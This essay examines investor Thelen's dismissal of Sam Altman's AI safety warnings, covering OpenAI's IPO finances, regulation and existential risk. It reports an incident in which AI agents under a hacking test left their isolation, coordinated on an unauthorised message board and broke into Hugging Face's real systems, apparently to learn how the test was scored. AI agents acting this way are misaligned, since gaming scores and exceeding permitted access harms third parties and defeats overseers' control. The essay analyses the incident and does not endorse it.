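Thelen is most specific about the danger that Europe will fall behind. According to his press office's summary, *Die nächsten fünf Jahre werden verrückter, als wir denken*, he told the Zurich congress in April 2026 that Europe was regulating itself "zu Tode" (to death) and thinking too small, while China and the United States pressed ahead with concrete plans. He argued that less regulation would greatly improve the position of European companies. The summary does not name a rule he would abolish, so it is unclear how much safety he would give up. Faster permits for data centres would reduce safety only slightly, but dropping a requirement to test powerful models before release could reduce it a lot.

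There is a good argument for putting Europe's lag first, although Thelen is not known to have made it. If only Europe slows down, it gives up income for little added safety, because a dangerous model built in California can still do damage in Bonn.

But every other country can reason the same way. Suppose Europe and America each gain 3 points from racing ahead, and each racer creates a danger that takes 2 points from both of them. Each side is better off racing whatever the other does, because it gains 3 points and loses only 2 from the danger it adds. But if both race, each gains 3 and loses 4, so both end up worse off than if neither had raced. The usual solution is an agreement that binds everyone, but no statement by Thelen on such an agreement for AI has turned up.

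Falling behind is also a different kind of loss from a catastrophe. A venture fund can put one million euros into each of ten start-ups, lose nine of the investments completely and still double its money if the tenth returns twenty million. This works because the fund can't lose more than one million on any start-up. Europe's lag resembles a failed investment because it is expensive, but people can try again, as Thelen did after Twisd went bankrupt. A catastrophe causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, and in the worst case nobody gets a second attempt. So even a small probability of catastrophe can matter more than a likely but limited loss.

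### The post on Altman and Amodei

Thelen came closest to answering such warnings in a LinkedIn post about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic. The post is undated on his website, where an English extract appeared in the *Newsroom* by 1 October 2026. According to the extract, Altman warns of losing control over AI, and Amodei goes further and sees a possible risk to all of humanity. Thelen calls Altman's recent statements "above all monetary policy". Altman is planning to take OpenAI public, and Thelen gives cutting the very expensive training runs as an example of this policy. "We need to slow down", he writes, "simply sounds better than 'we need to save money'".

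"Monetary policy" normally refers to what central banks do, so the phrase is probably a literal translation of the German *Geldpolitik*. Thelen seems to mean that Altman is mainly concerned with money. He makes this charge only against Altman. The extract contains no reply to Amodei's stronger warning, though the full post may contain one.

His argument, with the conclusion that many readers will draw from it, has four steps:

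1. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public.
2. Fewer training runs would save money, which would help before a share sale.
3. So Altman's warnings are chiefly about money.
4. So people can discount the warnings.

Thelen does not state the conclusion himself, and he may only have wanted to comment on Altman's motives. But he offers no other response to the warnings in the extract, so it is worth checking whether the conclusion would follow.

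### OpenAI's share sale and its training costs

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

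In an interview on 11 September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment" because of "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The timing partly supports Thelen's suspicion. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that one of the main considerations was the stock market debut of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. The safety incident that alarmed people most happened only in July. Altman may have been sincere about safety in September, but OpenAI already had a financial reason to wait.

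OpenAI's finances have since looked even weaker. It is now trying to raise at most 20 billion dollars at a valuation of 1.25 trillion, down from 30 billion at 1.4 trillion or more in September. Investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Thelen is also right that training is expensive. In an interview reported by Benzinga, Altman blamed OpenAI's lack of profit on how fast its training costs were growing. He also said that revenue roughly follows the amount of computing power the company has. OpenAI could therefore use chips freed from training to serve paying customers, so a slowdown might raise revenue as well as cut costs.

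But a company that trains less can fall behind its competitors. ThePrint reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars by August, compared with roughly 40 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI spent 30 billion a year on serving customers and 20 billion on training (both figures are invented), it would lose 10 billion. Halving the training budget would let it break even. If its ageing models then drove away a quarter of its customers, revenue would fall to 30 billion and the cost of serving them to 22.5 billion, for a loss of 2.5 billion. That loss is smaller than the original one, but the company would be shrinking, which matters to investors because they buy shares for future earnings.

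DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) describes the opposite motive. It reports that Altman and Amodei hope to use the money from their listings to outpace each other in building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. On this account, OpenAI wants to go public to train more.

Thelen's suspicion of a financial motive explains a joint slowdown better than one by OpenAI alone. If all the laboratories slow down together, they all save on training, and no customer can leave for a newer model elsewhere. In September Altman suggested that the leading AI companies might soon announce a pact to slow development.

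### Whether money explains Altman's warnings

Altman warned of catastrophe long before he had shares to sell to the public. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to require licences and tests for new models. The same month, he and Amodei signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

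A few days later Altman said OpenAI would not go public soon, because it might have to make decisions about superintelligence that shareholders would find strange. He also said he held no equity in the company, as Shin (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*. An IPO planned for 2027 therefore cannot explain why he began warning about AI.

It could still explain why Altman now wants to slow down, which is closer to what Thelen wrote. Altman did not sign the best-known proposal for a pause in 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. The letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI went on building stronger models for three more years, so it is fair to ask what changed in 2026.

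Altman himself attributes this to the models. He told Axios (2026) in early September that they were becoming superhuman in many ways and that progress on safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on. His behaviour in August is hard to explain as a way of saving money. The release of OpenAI's new model, Astra, depended on passing new safety checks, and holding back a trained model delays income without recovering the cost of training it.

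He has also asked for more outside control than a company would need just to cut its spending. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief researcher, called for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

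This would be an odd way to advertise shares whose price depends on much more capable models. But the proposal has cost OpenAI nothing so far, and it would also restrain Anthropic, which is ahead in revenue. Money may well affect when Altman speaks and which remedy he prefers, but the evidence does not support the claim that money is the main reason for his warnings.

### Whether the warnings are true

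Even if Altman cared only about money, that would not make AI safe. A roofer who says the roof leaks stands to profit from the repair, so a sensible owner looks in the attic before paying. If the roofer says this to everyone, his word is no evidence that the roof leaks or that it is sound. People can likewise ignore Altman's word and look at evidence from others.

The most important case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.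 The agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

That aim makes sense given how companies train agents. They reward an agent for completing tasks and scoring well, but the people who design the rewards cannot anticipate every way of raising the score. The agent may then learn to raise it in ways its makers would never have allowed. Researchers call this a misaligned goal, and a system can have one without hating anyone or being conscious.

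The break-in shows that a large group of agents can leave a test environment and cooperate on something their developers did not want, but it is not evidence that AI could wipe out humanity, which would take far greater capabilities and the failure of many more safeguards. Altman told Axios that people should not project all sorts of things onto this one incident. He based his call for caution on the speed of progress.

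Researchers who aren't selling AI shares also take the problem seriously. *Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* ("When AI becomes independent", 2026), on the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog, treats several break-ins during tests in mid-2026 as signs of one control problem. Companies train agents to act independently and solve problems, and the agents found solutions that nobody had intended or wanted. It warns that the consequences could be much worse if similar systems were part of critical infrastructure or military decision-making. It even considers an escalation between automated attack and defence systems conceivable.

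People inside AI companies are worried too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. *KI Risiken* (2026), a German trade site's report on a warning by over 1,000 AI professionals about loss of control, apparently refers to the same letter. Many signatories probably own shares in their employers. A slowdown could reduce the value of those shares, which is some evidence that the signatories are sincere, but it could also protect established companies from new competitors.

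Jacob Coxon's case is clearer, because Thelen's explanation of Altman cannot apply to someone who gave up money to speak. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, shortly before the company's expected IPO, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). He could be sincere and still be wrong.

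### The case for scepticism

Others share Thelen's suspicion of the AI companies. In November Amodei proposed a law for the leading laboratories that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make the laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). If compliance costs 50 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 50 billion spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up may not have 50 million at all.

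This is a serious objection to a badly written law. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the most powerful models, roughly as Amodei suggests. But a rule can favour large companies and still prevent harm. Drug approval, for example, favours manufacturers that can afford clinical trials but also keeps dangerous drugs off the market. Sacks's charge is about who gains from regulation, so it doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

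Other sceptics think the warnings exaggerate what AI can do. *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* (2026) ("What specific dangers does AI pose?") reports that some regard the visions of doom as science fiction, and asks whether such scenarios distract from the real dangers. The German AI researcher Andreas Dengel criticises Altman's claim that we are already in the "singularity", usually understood as the point at which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, he warns against this kind of hype and points out that OpenAI is among the companies pushing AI forward most aggressively.

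In an interview with Axios, Altman warned of "unknown waters" and also promised "much, much, much more capable models". People suspect marketing because, for a company looking for investors, a warning that its product is becoming dangerously powerful can also be an advertisement. But he does not always exaggerate the danger. In August, according to SiliconANGLE, he said he was worried both that AI might escape human control and that people frightened by this might give up too much liberty for safety.

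Thelen cannot easily argue that AI is too weak to be dangerous, because he expects General AI and a very unusual five years. He already agrees with much of what people who warn of catastrophe say about capabilities. To disagree with them about the danger, he would need a reason to think that people can keep control of such systems, for example that monitoring will improve as fast as the models do, or that companies will connect agents to important systems only after long trials. The post contains no such argument.

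### The same test for Thelen

Thelen has a financial interest of his own, because his AI fund holds chip companies and suppliers that would sell less if laboratories trained fewer models. If Altman's IPO plans are enough reason to discount his warnings, the same is true of Thelen's fund and his dismissal of them, though neither man's interest shows who is right.

In another LinkedIn post in his *Newsroom*, Thelen explains why he dropped out of a pitch on *Die Höhle der Löwen* before the founder, Diana zur Löwen, had spoken. He already held a stake in Zahnheld, a similar dental care start-up. He added that her pitch wasn't bad and her company wasn't nonsense. He handled the conflict of interest by keeping his own stake separate from the quality of her idea, and the warnings about AI should be treated the same way.

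### What he has said about existential risk

The summary of Thelen's February 2026 appearance on *ungeskriptet* lists as a big question how to deal with the existential risks of a technology that is developing faster than any before it. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future. The summary, *Podcast „ungeskriptet“*, does not include an answer, though Thelen may well have given one in the episode. The question may also have come from the host.

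Thelen has no known comments on either of the 2023 appeals, and it is not known whether he signed them. He also has no known comments on misaligned goals or the misuse of AI, for example to help make a pathogen. His only known remark on loss of control is the post about Altman, which deals with the motives of the person giving the warning.

These dangers call for different answers. Someone who fears misuse wants to know how a company will stop criminals from getting dangerous help from a model that does exactly what its user asks. With misaligned goals, the problem is the model's own behaviour, and the user may be harmless. Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct a system, so the answer has to explain who could shut it down and how they would notice the problem in time.

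He complained about regulation in April, three months before the Hugging Face break-in. The post on Altman probably came after the break-in, but the extract does not mention it. No later statement found so far shows whether the break-in changed his mind about which rules Europe can do without.
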